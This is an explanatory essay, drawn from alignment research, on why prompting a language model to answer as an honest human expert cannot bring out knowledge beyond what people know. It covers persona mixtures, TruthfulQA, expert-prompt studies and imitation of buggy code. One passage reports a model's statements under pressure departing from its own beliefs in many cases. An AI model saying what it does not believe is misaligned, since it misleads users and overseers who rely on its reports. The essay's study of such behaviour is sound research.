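# Why prompting for a truthful human persona cannot elicit superhuman knowledge

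## What would it mean for a language model to know something no person knows?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is given the text so far, and it can write a sentence or a whole essay by repeatedly picking a word and adding it to the text. Most people know these models as assistants that answer questions. A common way to get accurate answers is to write the prompt so that the answer seems to come from an honest, well-informed person.

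An argument from AI alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, holds that a model prompted to write as a truthful person will write only what such a person could plausibly know. Its answers will leave out anything it has worked out beyond human knowledge. The argument assumes that a model can have knowledge no person has. It isn't obvious what that would mean, or how a program that learns from human writing could acquire such knowledge.

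### Predicting text

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, including books, news, computer code and forum threads. The model is given the beginning of a document and assigns probabilities to the words that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next words more probable. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, illustrates the task with the fragment "The Eiffel Tower is in", after which a well-trained model gives "Paris" the highest probability. The model's strategies emerge in training, without anyone writing rules for them, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls them "inscrutable" even to the company's own developers.

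A model at this stage is called a base model, and the text a user gives it to continue is called a prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting as conditioning in the probability theory sense. The user supplies one observation, that the prompt appears in some document, and the model returns a probability distribution over the text that would follow. A different prompt implies a different document, and often a different speaker.

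The assistants that the public uses have gone through further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how developers feed the model dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, then adjust the model until the Assistant's turns are helpful and accurate. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), this training usually involves example conversations to copy, a written specification of good conduct, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score from human raters or from a model of their preferences.

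A persona is the speaker a model writes as, whether a prompt or further training sets it up. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term by what persists across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the persona and the situation together predict the text. A text predictor would learn personas because working out who is speaking makes the next sentence easier to predict. Marks and colleagues gave a base model the start of a story in which Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. In the model's continuation, David faces a dilemma and writes a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to keep track of the fact that David wanted the job and Linda didn't know.

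### Why predicting writers takes knowledge of the world

A perfect predictor of text has to do more than model personas. In another example from Marks and colleagues, a document contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. Understanding the author's character isn't enough to predict the digits 9,716, so the model has to multiply.

Hubinger and colleagues generalize the point by comparing the training corpus to a camera. People write about some of what happens in the world, software collects some of that writing, and the model learns to predict the result. What people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a model of the author alone would predict badly. Hubinger and colleagues expect a language model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in detail and remote matters only coarsely, because additional detail improves accuracy less and less.

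Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a list in which each entry contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor that gets the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. No ordinary computer can do that in a reasonable time when the primes are large, so the example doesn't describe an ability that any model has. It does show that better prediction may keep requiring abilities the writers lacked.

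In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Collin Burns gave a more everyday example, in which developers train a model to predict news articles from their publication dates, and it becomes very good at predicting articles dated in the future. To predict an article about an election result, the model needs to know how people will vote as well as how journalists write. A model that got such articles right year after year would need information about how economies, wars and epidemics develop that no reader of today's papers has. Burns expected that a large enough model of this kind would have a superhuman picture of the world "in an important sense", but he added that nobody knew, even in principle, how to recover its knowledge.

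The example is hypothetical and might not work as described. All the training text comes from the past, and Hubinger and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model would generalize to later dates. The model in the example predicts articles, so if the newspapers of 2035 get a story wrong, an accurate prediction will contain the same mistake. The model may represent what really happened, as one of the causes of what reporters will write, without including it in the predicted article.

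### What "knows" means here

To allow for that possibility, we can say that a model knows X if it holds information about X and uses it in some task, whether or not the information appears in its answers. Such information is the model's latent knowledge, and superhuman knowledge is latent knowledge that no person has. The news predictor has latent knowledge of an election if it uses information it holds about the election to write the article, even if it answers a direct question about the election with only a pundit's guess.

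Requiring that a model use its information keeps the definition from being too broad. A program that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may behave as if it followed the rule "pointed ears mean cat" and equally as if it followed "slit pupils mean cat", so its behaviour alone doesn't show which rule it uses. Budding borrows from the philosopher Martin Davies a notion of tacit knowledge in which some structure inside the system must cause the behaviour. This is stricter than requiring behaviour that fits a rule, but it doesn't require a readable entry in a database. One can test for such a structure by interfering with it. Budding cites an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model's stored association to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When asked about walking to the tower, the edited model gave directions past the Brandenburg Gate. The edit changed answers to questions that the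 experimenters had not targeted, which is good evidence that the model was using the association. Budding grants that many philosophers would not call this knowledge, since they tie knowledge to justified true belief and to a grasp of the concepts involved.

Researchers have measured the other half of the definition, information that is present but unexpressed. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) note that the field has no settled definition of knowledge for language models. They propose measuring it by pairing right answers with wrong ones and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. If the question is the capital of France and the candidates are Paris, London and Rome, there are two pairs, and a model that scores Paris above London but below Rome gets 0.5. They computed this figure first from the probabilities the model gives to words, then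 by using a small classifier to read its internal activations. Across three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, the internal figure was 40 per cent higher on average, with the gap ranging from 14 to 57 per cent depending on the model. In 9 per cent of the questions, the right answer ranked first internally but never appeared in 1,000 sampled answers.

These striking results are only part of the evidence needed to show that a model knows something no person knows. The questions came from Wikidata, a public database, so people knew all the answers and could grade the classifier. Also, finding information in a model with a classifier shows that the model holds the information, but not that the model uses it.

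### What this leaves open about belief

Knowing in this sense doesn't imply believing. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it lets an observer predict its behaviour. By that standard, there is fairly good evidence that the best current models have beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) presented each case to a model in 16 different prompts. For instance, some asked for the probability that a patient has kidney disease, and others asked for a decision on testing or a bet at stated odds. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They were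 much less accurate for weaker models.

A sceptic can accept all these results and reply that useful prediction isn't belief. Smolin and Wilder also leave open whether such a belief would belong to the base model, to the model in one particular conversation, or to a persona. Marks and colleagues are comfortable ascribing beliefs to a character but wary of ascribing them to the model that generates it.

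A model can hold information that the persona it is playing lacks. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models write as historical figures, including Charles Darwin in 1882, who denies knowing anything about DNA. The prompts changed the models' answers thoroughly but only slightly changed how the models internally marked statements as true or false. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand, and the working definition doesn't need the word. The model playing Darwin still holds information about DNA, which it uses in other tasks.

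### Breadth, better estimates, and facts beyond checking

"Superhuman knowledge" covers things that differ a good deal in how far they are out of human reach.

The mildest sense is breadth. A model could name the record label of every album and the maker of every aircraft. Some collector or engineer knows each of these facts, but nobody knows all of them. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) already credited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a "remarkable breadth of shallow knowledge".

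A model could also know more than people by making better estimates from the same evidence. For example, it might read a patient's age, blood pressure and history and estimate the odds of kidney disease more accurately than any physician who reads the same file. The physician would understand the estimate and could have given the same number. People could check the model's accuracy afterwards by testing a few thousand patients and comparing its estimates with how many have the disease.

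Facts that people can neither state nor check are even further from human knowledge. Evans and colleagues compare people facing a very advanced AI system to a hunter-gatherer asked to judge the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The hunter-gatherer has no fossils, no dating methods and no concept of evolution over millions of years. He couldn't have come up with the claim, and when he hears it, he can't tell it from a myth. The model may also have trouble putting such facts into words. Burns worried that a model could have superhuman concepts without any link to language. He thought this was true of MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go without learning from human text.

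The limit on human personas hardly matters when a model's knowledge exceeds a person's only in breadth, because a user can ask for a musicologist for one question and an aircraft engineer for another, and each can plausibly have the answer. It starts to matter when the model can make better estimates than people can. A faithful portrayal of a physician gives the physician's estimate, though the model's own may be better. The argument is strongest for facts that people can neither state nor check, because no human speaker, however expert, would be likely to state them, and no human examiner could notice that they were missing.

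### Truthful and honest

It is tempting to think that a prompt could get round this by insisting on the truth. Two words that everyday speech treats as near-synonyms need separating first. Evans and colleagues define them, together with a third, as conditions on every statement S:

- Truthful: if the speaker states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the speaker states S, then the speaker believes S.
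- Undeluded: if the speaker believes S, then S is true.

Honesty guarantees truthfulness only when combined with freedom from delusion, because an honest person can be wrong. For example, Darwin could honestly have said that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, which is one of the statements Sturgeon and colleagues use for their Darwin. Educated people of his day accepted this idea, but physicists later abandoned it.

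The definitions also require different checks. Checking truthfulness means comparing a statement with the world, which people can't do for facts beyond their reach. For honesty, the comparison is with the speaker's beliefs, and when a model faithfully portrays a person, those are the character's beliefs. An honest naturalist of 1882 will say that the aether exists and that he has never heard of DNA, whatever information the model has about either.

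## How does asking for a truthful speaker change a model's answers?

A base model's prediction of how a prompt continues allows for the different sources the prompt could have come from. "What happens if you break a mirror?" could come from a science worksheet, a children's story or a page about superstitions, and the next line would be different in each. Asking for a truthful speaker makes some of these sources more probable and others less.

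### A mixture of possible authors

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put this into a formula. They study how well models can stand in for human users in a dialogue, so truthfulness isn't their subject, but the formula applies to any text. With a finite list of possible speakers $z$, it is:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_z p(\text{answer} \mid \text{context}, z)\; p(z \mid \text{context})$$

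The last term is the speaker's weight, which is the probability that this speaker is writing, given the text so far. The term before it is the probability that this speaker would give the answer. Multiplying the two terms for each speaker and adding the results gives the probability of the answer. A "speaker" is more specific than a person, because Kang and colleagues let $z$ include passing states such as emotions and goals.

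The training text has no labels for $z$, but many different people wrote it. If the corpus were representative and training perfect, the model's predictions would match the distribution of what people write. Kang and colleagues tested this on seven open models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to real human replies and to its own. The base models assigned nearly equal probabilities to both, but the assistant versions of the same models assigned much higher probabilities to their own replies.

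A small example shows what a prompt can do to such a mixture. Suppose that only two kinds of speaker might be answering a set of factual questions. Careful speakers are right 90 per cent of the time and careless ones 50 per cent. If a bare question puts 40 per cent of the weight on careful speakers, and the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy is

0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.66.

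Now the user adds some text that raises the weight on careful speakers to 85 per cent:

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.84.

Accuracy has risen by 18 points, although the model has learned nothing new. It would reach 90 per cent if all the weight were on careful speakers. Reweighting can't raise it any further, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. To exceed 90 per cent, the prompt would have to add a speaker who is more accurate than anyone in the mix.

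In the example, the added text raised the odds on a careful speaker from 40:60 to 85:15, a factor of 8.5. By Bayes' rule, that text must be 8.5 times as probable in a document where a careful speaker answers as in one where a careless speaker does. Whether any particular words meet that condition depends on how people have used them.

### What the words "tell me the truth" are evidence of

In *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander considered the most obvious wording, "Please tell me the truth." He thought that if a model said breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, putting this request before the question and asking again might well work. Models answer in French when a prompt asks for French, because French text usually follows such a request, and a request for the truth could work the same way.

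He objected that such a request works only to the extent that these words accompany true answers in the corpus. People tend to say "tell me the truth" when they suspect a lie. Judges demand the truth from witnesses because witnesses have strong reasons to lie. If false answers follow the phrase more often than an ordinary question, adding it will make a false answer more likely. For instance, if the phrase were twice as common before careless speakers as before careful ones, the weight on careful speakers in the example above would fall from 40 to 25 per cent, and accuracy would fall from 66 to 60 per cent.

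Alexander correctly concluded that no wording of the prompt can guarantee a true answer. That doesn't settle how well such prompts work on average, which researchers had already measured for one well-known model.

### What a "helpful" prompt did to GPT-3

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It tests for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are probable in its training text. On these questions, misinformed speakers have a lot of weight in the mixture.

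On these questions, larger models generally did worse. When the question was what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model's answer was "You smash a mirror", and the largest model's answer was seven years of bad luck. Part of this pattern could come from the selection of questions, since Lin and colleagues discarded drafts that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right. But when they changed one to three words in a question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Smaller models also did better than larger ones on the original questions in the GPT-Neo/J family, which wasn't used to select them. Both results suggest that the larger models were simply better at predicting what people write.

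Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 six different prompts. The default was a list of unrelated trivia questions with answers. A "helpful" prompt encouraged truthful answers, and a "harmful" one encouraged the opposite. These are the results for four of the six, in per cent of answers:

| Prompt | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |
| Default | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
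| Long-form | 35.7 | 86.9 | 24.0 |
| Helpful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |

The helpful prompt nearly tripled the share of true answers. A person who had internet access and was advised to spend two minutes on each question gave true answers to 94 per cent of the questions, and 87 per cent of this person's answers were both true and informative.

The gain looks much smaller in the last column. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as true if it avoided asserting anything false, so "No comment" always counted as true. With the helpful prompt, GPT-3 gave far fewer answers that were informative and false (42 per cent, down from 79), but it gave true and informative answers to only about 26 more questions out of 817. None of the six prompts raised the share of true and informative answers above 24 per cent. Most of the new weight went to speakers who decline to answer, and little went to speakers who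 know the answer. Declining is better than repeating a superstition, but it doesn't bring out any knowledge.

Later models did better. Lin and colleagues added results for four, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web. WebGPT scored best but was still far behind the human participant. Among the largest of the newer models, truthfulness increased with size again, but slowly.

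The benchmark has since become standard in experiments on other topics, and its scores now need to be interpreted with some care. Many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model can gain points by learning this pattern. Lin and colleagues also published the questions and reference answers, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### Where a model finds a truthful speaker

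It is a little surprising that a general request for truth works, because nobody labels the training text as true or false and no author in it is right about everything. A model could have learned separately that one author is reliable on vaccines and another on tax law, without learning a general concept of a truthful speaker that the request could invoke.

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation based on similarities in how reliable authors write. Authors who are reliable in different fields may share a formal style, for example, or agree on certain facts. A model that learns these common features can treat the authors as one group and predict that a new member will be reliable too. Joshi and colleagues call this group a "truthful persona", so a persona in their sense covers many speakers.

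Joshi and colleagues' evidence comes partly from testing Alpaca, a small assistant model, on the TruthfulQA questions. They trained a small classifier, known as a probe, on Alpaca's internal activations to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe used only the activations for the question, before Alpaca had written anything. It scored about 65 per cent on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, which was better than guessing. Something in the question had already made a truthful or an untruthful answer more likely, and the researchers suspect it was the question's style or its false assumptions.

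They then trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions are about unrelated facts, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about the climate. The share of truthful answers still rose from 39 to 74 per cent. Training on false answers instead lowered it to 10 per cent, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. Putting 20 truthful examples in the prompt, without further training, also made a substantial difference, but 10 did not.

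These results fit the idea of a group of truthful speakers, but the habit of answering "no" could explain some of them. Joshi and colleagues therefore also tested a different collection of misconceptions. Truthful training raised the score on it only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31 per cent. The evidence that the effect carries over to other material is thus much stronger for untruthful training.

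To test where the grouping comes from, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each equation began with a speaker's name and used an invented operator that had a true and a false meaning. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, a reliable speaker would usually write 5 for the numbers 3 and 2, and an unreliable one would usually write 1. Of the seven speakers, A, B and C used all four operators in the training data, while D, E, F and G used only three. The researchers then tested what the models predicted when D, E, F or G used the fourth operator for the first time.

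In one version of this world, A and B were reliable on every operator and C on none. The model predicted true answers for G, who had been reliable on the other three operators, and false answers for D, who had been unreliable on all of them. In the other version, A, B and C were each reliable on only two operators, with little overlap, so there was no group of generally reliable speakers. The model tended to predict false answers even for G. It had seen the same true meanings in both versions, but the second gave it no basis for connecting them.

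Probes on the activations of the model from the first version could recover both the true and the false answer, whichever speaker was named. For D, they recovered the true answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for an unrelated control answer. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the speaker. If large models do the same, a prompt for a truthful speaker only has to change which answer the model outputs. They didn't test this on large models. Their toy world is also simpler in some ways, because it names every speaker and true answers are no harder to compute than false ones.

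The model could give G the right answers only because A and B had used the fourth operator correctly in the training data. Joshi and colleagues note that, if their hypothesis is right, a model couldn't extend truthfulness to contexts where the training data contains no truthful statements. They define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept. The mechanism therefore selects a speaker who agrees with the experts, which is very useful for avoiding superstitions, such as those about mirrors, but gives no access to anything the experts have missed.

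### Do expert personas make newer models more accurate?

Users often ask for competence more directly, with prompts such as "You are an expert in biology". Most recent experiments on these prompts use assistant models, which are less accurately described as a mixture of speakers. Kang and colleagues argue that training a model to be an assistant gives it one consistent voice, so the context influences the speaker's personality much less. A persona prompt then acts partly as an instruction to that assistant.

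The broadest of these experiments found small effects. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For TruthfulQA, for example, they told the model it was "an expert in fact-checking". Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. Over all models and tasks, using one fixed expert per task did not significantly improve results.

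Choosing a new expert for every question worked better, provided the expertise was narrow. For a question about the Minoans, an expert in Minoan civilization helped more than an expert in history. The average effects were still small. Each step towards a narrower specialism added 0.8 percentage points, and each step up in education added 0.7. A narrow label also gives the model information about the question's topic, so some of the gain may come from that information rather than from the speaker.

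Irrelevant details in a persona sometimes affected accuracy more than expertise did. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the models personas with a name or a favourite colour, and the worst of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points on some tasks. A drop that large is hard to explain by what such a speaker would know. A favourite colour might suggest a younger author, but it seems at least as likely that the models are sensitive to irrelevant text.

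Expert prompts can also make answers less accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, studied six models. They report that accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 71.6 per cent without a persona to 68.0 with a very short one and 66.3 with a long one. In one example, they asked Mistral-7B for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. When prompted to act as a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

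Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. They didn't test this explanation directly, but the pattern of gains and losses fits it. With an expert persona, answers that depend on format and tone scored higher on a ten-point scale, while answers in coding, mathematics and the humanities scored lower. Two models trained on transcripts of step-by-step reasoning did better in reasoning, coding and science with any persona, whether or not its expertise matched the question, so the extra text in the prompt is a more likely cause of their improvement than the persona's expertise.

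Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, studied longer answers and included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They ran real requests in which users had assigned a role, with and without that role. A language model graded most of the results. Adding the role raised expert depth, which includes weighing trade-offs and noticing special cases, in seven of the eight models, by as much as 20 percentage points.

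In one of their examples, a user wanted a program to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. The plain request produced a generic plan. When the user added "as a data scientist", the answer included a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. Doctors know this, and the model already had the information, but the plain request hadn't brought it out.

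It is much less clear that the roles made the answers more accurate. For seven of the eight models, the main grader found more correct statements about the subject in the answers with roles, but when Ji and colleagues had graders from other model families score a sample of 200 pairs, the direction of the effect depended on the grader. The answers with roles also tended to contain more unsupported details, mostly because they were longer. In the largest Qwen model, a third of these details were statistics. All eight models also became 17 to 30 points worse at following explicit constraints such as a word limit. A user who judges an answer by how expert it sounds could easily overestimate how much the role improved it.

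These studies give little reason to expect an expert persona to make a current assistant more accurate on factual questions. This is consistent with the mixture formula, because developers already train assistants to answer accurately, so asking for a careful speaker may change little. In the example with two kinds of speaker, increasing the share of careful speakers from 95 per cent to 100 per cent raises accuracy by only two percentage points.

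Prompts that ask for honesty rather than accuracy can have larger effects. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test in which instructions and requests could push a model towards dishonest claims. A prompt that told the model to reason in set stages, acknowledging what it knew and where its instructions conflicted, raised its honesty score from 44.8 to 56.8 per cent. This score doesn't measure whether the model's beliefs were true.

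*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures accuracy and honesty separately by first asking a model what it believes and then pressuring it to say something different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's beliefs were correct in 86 per cent of cases, but its statements under pressure matched its beliefs in only 69 per cent. If a prompt made the model perfectly honest, its statements would always match its beliefs, but 14 per cent of its statements would still be false.

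## Why can an honest character say no more than such a person would know?

An honest character says only what it believes, and people's beliefs depend on what they have been able to observe and work out. A base model writing as an honest person may have much more information than that person would, but if it predicts the person's words well, it will leave that information out.

Burns made this argument in 2022 to explain why he and his colleagues were trying to read what a model knows from its internal activations rather than from its answers. He wrote that GPT-3's answers essentially predict what people would say, which makes them an unreliable guide to the truth.

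Hubinger and colleagues applied the same reasoning to skills in 2023. They considered a model that predicts only documents that could exist today. Such a model might be able to do a task better than anyone alive plausibly could, but prompts about the present won't elicit that skill, because the model will predict that nobody does the task that well.

They also gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" to continue. The continuation opened with regret that there was no single solution, followed by general remarks about what one might involve. GPT-3.5 presumably had no solution to withhold, and OpenAI had trained it further on human feedback, so this doesn't test for hidden knowledge in a base model. But it does show why an ambitious heading may fail to produce an ambitious text. Most documents with such a title don't contain a full solution, and a good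 predictor will have learned that.

### The four premises

The argument can be set out as four premises:

1. The model outputs what it predicts the speaker would say.
2. The prompt picks out a human speaker.
3. An honest speaker reports only their own beliefs.
4. Those beliefs rest on evidence and reasoning available to people.

If all four premises are true, the model's answers contain only what a person with that evidence would probably believe. This limit is the human ceiling. Each premise depends on an assumption that someone could dispute.

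Premise 1, that the model outputs its prediction of what the speaker would say, assumes a base model whose user samples from its predictions without altering them. Marks and colleagues give the example of code. Base models have learned from both good and bad code and can write good code, but they often don't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation.

The human ceiling concerns only mistakes where the model has the right answer but writes a speaker who lacks it. The premise doesn't cover mistakes that come from the model's own ignorance. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the right temperature. Only the first case corresponds to the human ceiling. Objections to premise 1 usually involve changing how the model produces answers. For instance,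 a user can take the most probable answer instead of a sample, and developers can use reinforcement learning to reward right answers whether or not a person would have given them.

Premise 2, that the prompt picks out a human speaker, assumes that the user can't ask for the truth directly. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a prompt can condition a model only on observations, not on facts. A line such as "All the answers below are correct" or "Please tell me the truth" is only evidence about what kind of document it appears in, and in a corpus written mostly by people, the most likely author is a person. An objector might reply that a prompt can describe some other speaker, such as a superintelligent machine, or use a format with no apparent speaker, such as a table of measurements.

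Premise 3, that an honest speaker reports only their own beliefs, follows almost directly from the definition of honesty. But a user who asks for an honest answer probably wants the model's information rather than the character's beliefs. If a model had a view of its own and could be made to state it, its honest answers would no longer be limited to what a person believes. Someone would then need a way to distinguish the model's view from a simulated person's.

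Premise 4, that the speaker's beliefs rest on evidence available to people, is harder to state correctly than it looks. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) imagines a language model trained to predict astronomical records. The model might learn a cycle in the observations that no astronomer has noticed. Its predictions of what astronomers will record next would then be superhuman predictions about the sky, even though an ordinary observer could honestly write every predicted entry.

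But the observer could write the entry only after looking through the telescope on a night that hasn't come yet. The premise therefore has to specify a time and place. A speaker can know only what people could learn from the evidence available when and where the model takes the speaker to be writing. A prompt that moves the speaker to a place or time with better evidence would also raise the limit on what the speaker can know, if the model can predict what the speaker would find there.

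### How accurate is a perfect imitation?

If a predictor is perfectly calibrated and the user samples from it at temperature 1, its answers to questions like those in its corpus will be, on average, exactly as accurate as those of the speakers who fit the prompt. These are the speakers who could have written the prompt's document, weighted by how probable it is that each did. "Perfectly calibrated" here means that, for every question, the probability the predictor gives each answer equals the weighted share of these speakers who would give it. (This is stricter than the usual meaning, which requires only that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time.) Sampling at temperature 1 means that the model picks words in proportion to their probabilities.

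The derivation starts with training. For a question $x$, let $h(y \mid x)$ be the share of fitting speakers who would answer $y$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the model's probability for the same answer. Training minimizes a quantity called cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives low probabilities to what people actually wrote. It splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y h(y \mid x)\log q(y \mid x) = H(h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, q)$$

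The first part, $H(h)$, measures how much the speakers' answers vary, and the model can't change it. The second part measures how far the model's probabilities are from the speakers' frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match, so perfect training gives $q = h$.

Now let $y^*$ be the right answer, $w_z(x)$ the weight on speaker $z$, and $a_z(x)$ the probability that this speaker answers correctly. The model's chance of being right is

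$$q(y^* \mid x) = h(y^* \mid x) = \sum_z w_z(x)\, a_z(x)$$

Averaged over the questions, the left side is the model's accuracy and the right side is the speakers' average accuracy. The model's knowledge of the right answer doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the output only by helping the model predict what the speakers would say.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) proves a closely related result about a learner with unlimited data from several experts, where a randomly chosen expert answers each question. The best possible predictor of this data outputs the average of the experts' answers. Its expected score is therefore an average of theirs, so at least one expert scores at least as well. This holds for any way of scoring individual answers. The paper also shows that sampling at a lower temperature can sometimes beat every expert.

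Their proof assumes that all the experts face the same questions and are equally likely to answer each one. Without that assumption, they note, a predictor might beat every expert by weighting them differently from question to question. Suppose half the questions are medical and half are legal. A physician and a lawyer each get 90 per cent right in their own field and 30 per cent in the other's, so each scores 60 per cent overall. If the two are equally likely to answer any question, a perfect imitation of their answers also scores 60 per cent. If physicians instead answer all the medical questions in the corpus and lawyers all the legal ones, the imitation scores 90 per cent.

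This doesn't raise the imitation above human level, because it is still no better than the physician on medical questions or the lawyer on legal ones. It only covers more subjects, since on each question a weighted average can't exceed its largest term.

### A thousand hard questions

This invented example shows how much knowledge a model could leave unsaid. Suppose a base model has enough information to answer 950 of 1,000 hard research questions, and a user prompts it to answer as an honest expert. Real honest experts would decline to answer 700 of the questions and get 165 of the other 300 right.

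On average, a perfect imitation will decline 700 questions and answer 300, getting 165 right and 135 wrong. The derivation above applies to refusals and errors as well as right answers, because the model reproduces the frequency of each.

The model could have answered all but 50 of the questions correctly, including at least 650 of the 700 it declined and at least 85 of the 135 it got wrong. A user who sees only the output would mistake the character's knowledge, which is about that of an expert in the field, for the model's.

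Forbidding the character to say "I don't know" would not help much, because an expert who has to answer everything will guess. If experts guess right on 10 per cent of the questions they would have declined, the imitation gives 70 more right answers and 630 more wrong ones. That brings its total to 235 right answers, still far short of 950, and the user can no longer tell which answers are guesses.

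### Why better prediction does not help

Training a larger model on more text would not close this gap. Better prediction raises the character's score only until it matches an expert's. A weak model might get only 60 of the thousand questions right, because it can't yet reproduce expert knowledge. As it improves, its score rises towards 165 and then stops, since any further increase would make it a worse predictor of experts. If the model later becomes able to answer 990 questions instead of 950, a perfect imitation will still give 165 right answers, and the number of right answers the model could give but doesn't will rise from at least 785 to at least 825.

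The model's additional knowledge may still help it predict what experts will say. To imitate them exactly, it has to predict which questions they will get right, which they will decline, and which mistakes they will make on the others. Knowing the right answer can help with this, but the model uses that knowledge to reproduce the experts' ignorance and errors more accurately.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of false answers that respond differently to scale. When asked for 1,241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. It had not learned the patterns in its training data well enough, and larger models should make fewer such mistakes. Imitative falsehoods, such as the claim that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, should become more common as models get better at predicting text, which fits the larger models' lower scores on TruthfulQA.

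Code offers a cleaner test, because researchers can run a program to see whether it works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 158 programming problems. The prompt for each problem began with three other problems and their solutions, which were either all correct or all subtly wrong. The bugs were ordinary, such as a count that was off by one, and the buggy code often ran without errors but gave the wrong answer.

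Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues considered whether the buggy prompts were so unusual that they confused the model, but thought this unlikely to matter much because the public code Codex learned from contains plenty of similar bugs.

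*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, even after buggy examples, and attributes the growing gap to unwanted imitation. Buggy code in the corpus usually comes before more buggy code, so a better predictor continues in the same way. The result is good evidence for premise 1, that a model outputs what it predicts rather than the best it can do. It doesn't test the human ceiling, because people can write correct code, and a prompt with correct examples was enough to elicit it.

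That difference affects how anyone could show that a model is capable of more than its output suggests. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a small amount of further training can bring the ability out, or if the model can do another task known to require the ability. With Codex, a better prompt was available. If the argument is right, no prompt for a human speaker can bring out superhuman knowledge, so the evidence would have to come from further training or from another task that uses the knowledge.

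More recent evidence from code models supports the claim that models tend to imitate errors, but not the claim that larger models do so more. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) studied the StarCoder2 models, which have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. The models reproduced programmers' bugs more readily than the fixes, with very little difference between the three sizes. They did this even where the training data contained the fix more often than the bug. A perfectly calibrated predictor would presumably favour the fix in many of those cases. Real models can therefore do worse than the people they imitate, and the equality derived above is an ideal that they may not reach.

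### Refusals and shared errors

In the thousand-question example, the model fails to pass on its knowledge by answering "I don't know" to 700 questions and giving wrong answers to 135. The refusals are less harmful because a user who reads "I don't know" knows to look elsewhere.

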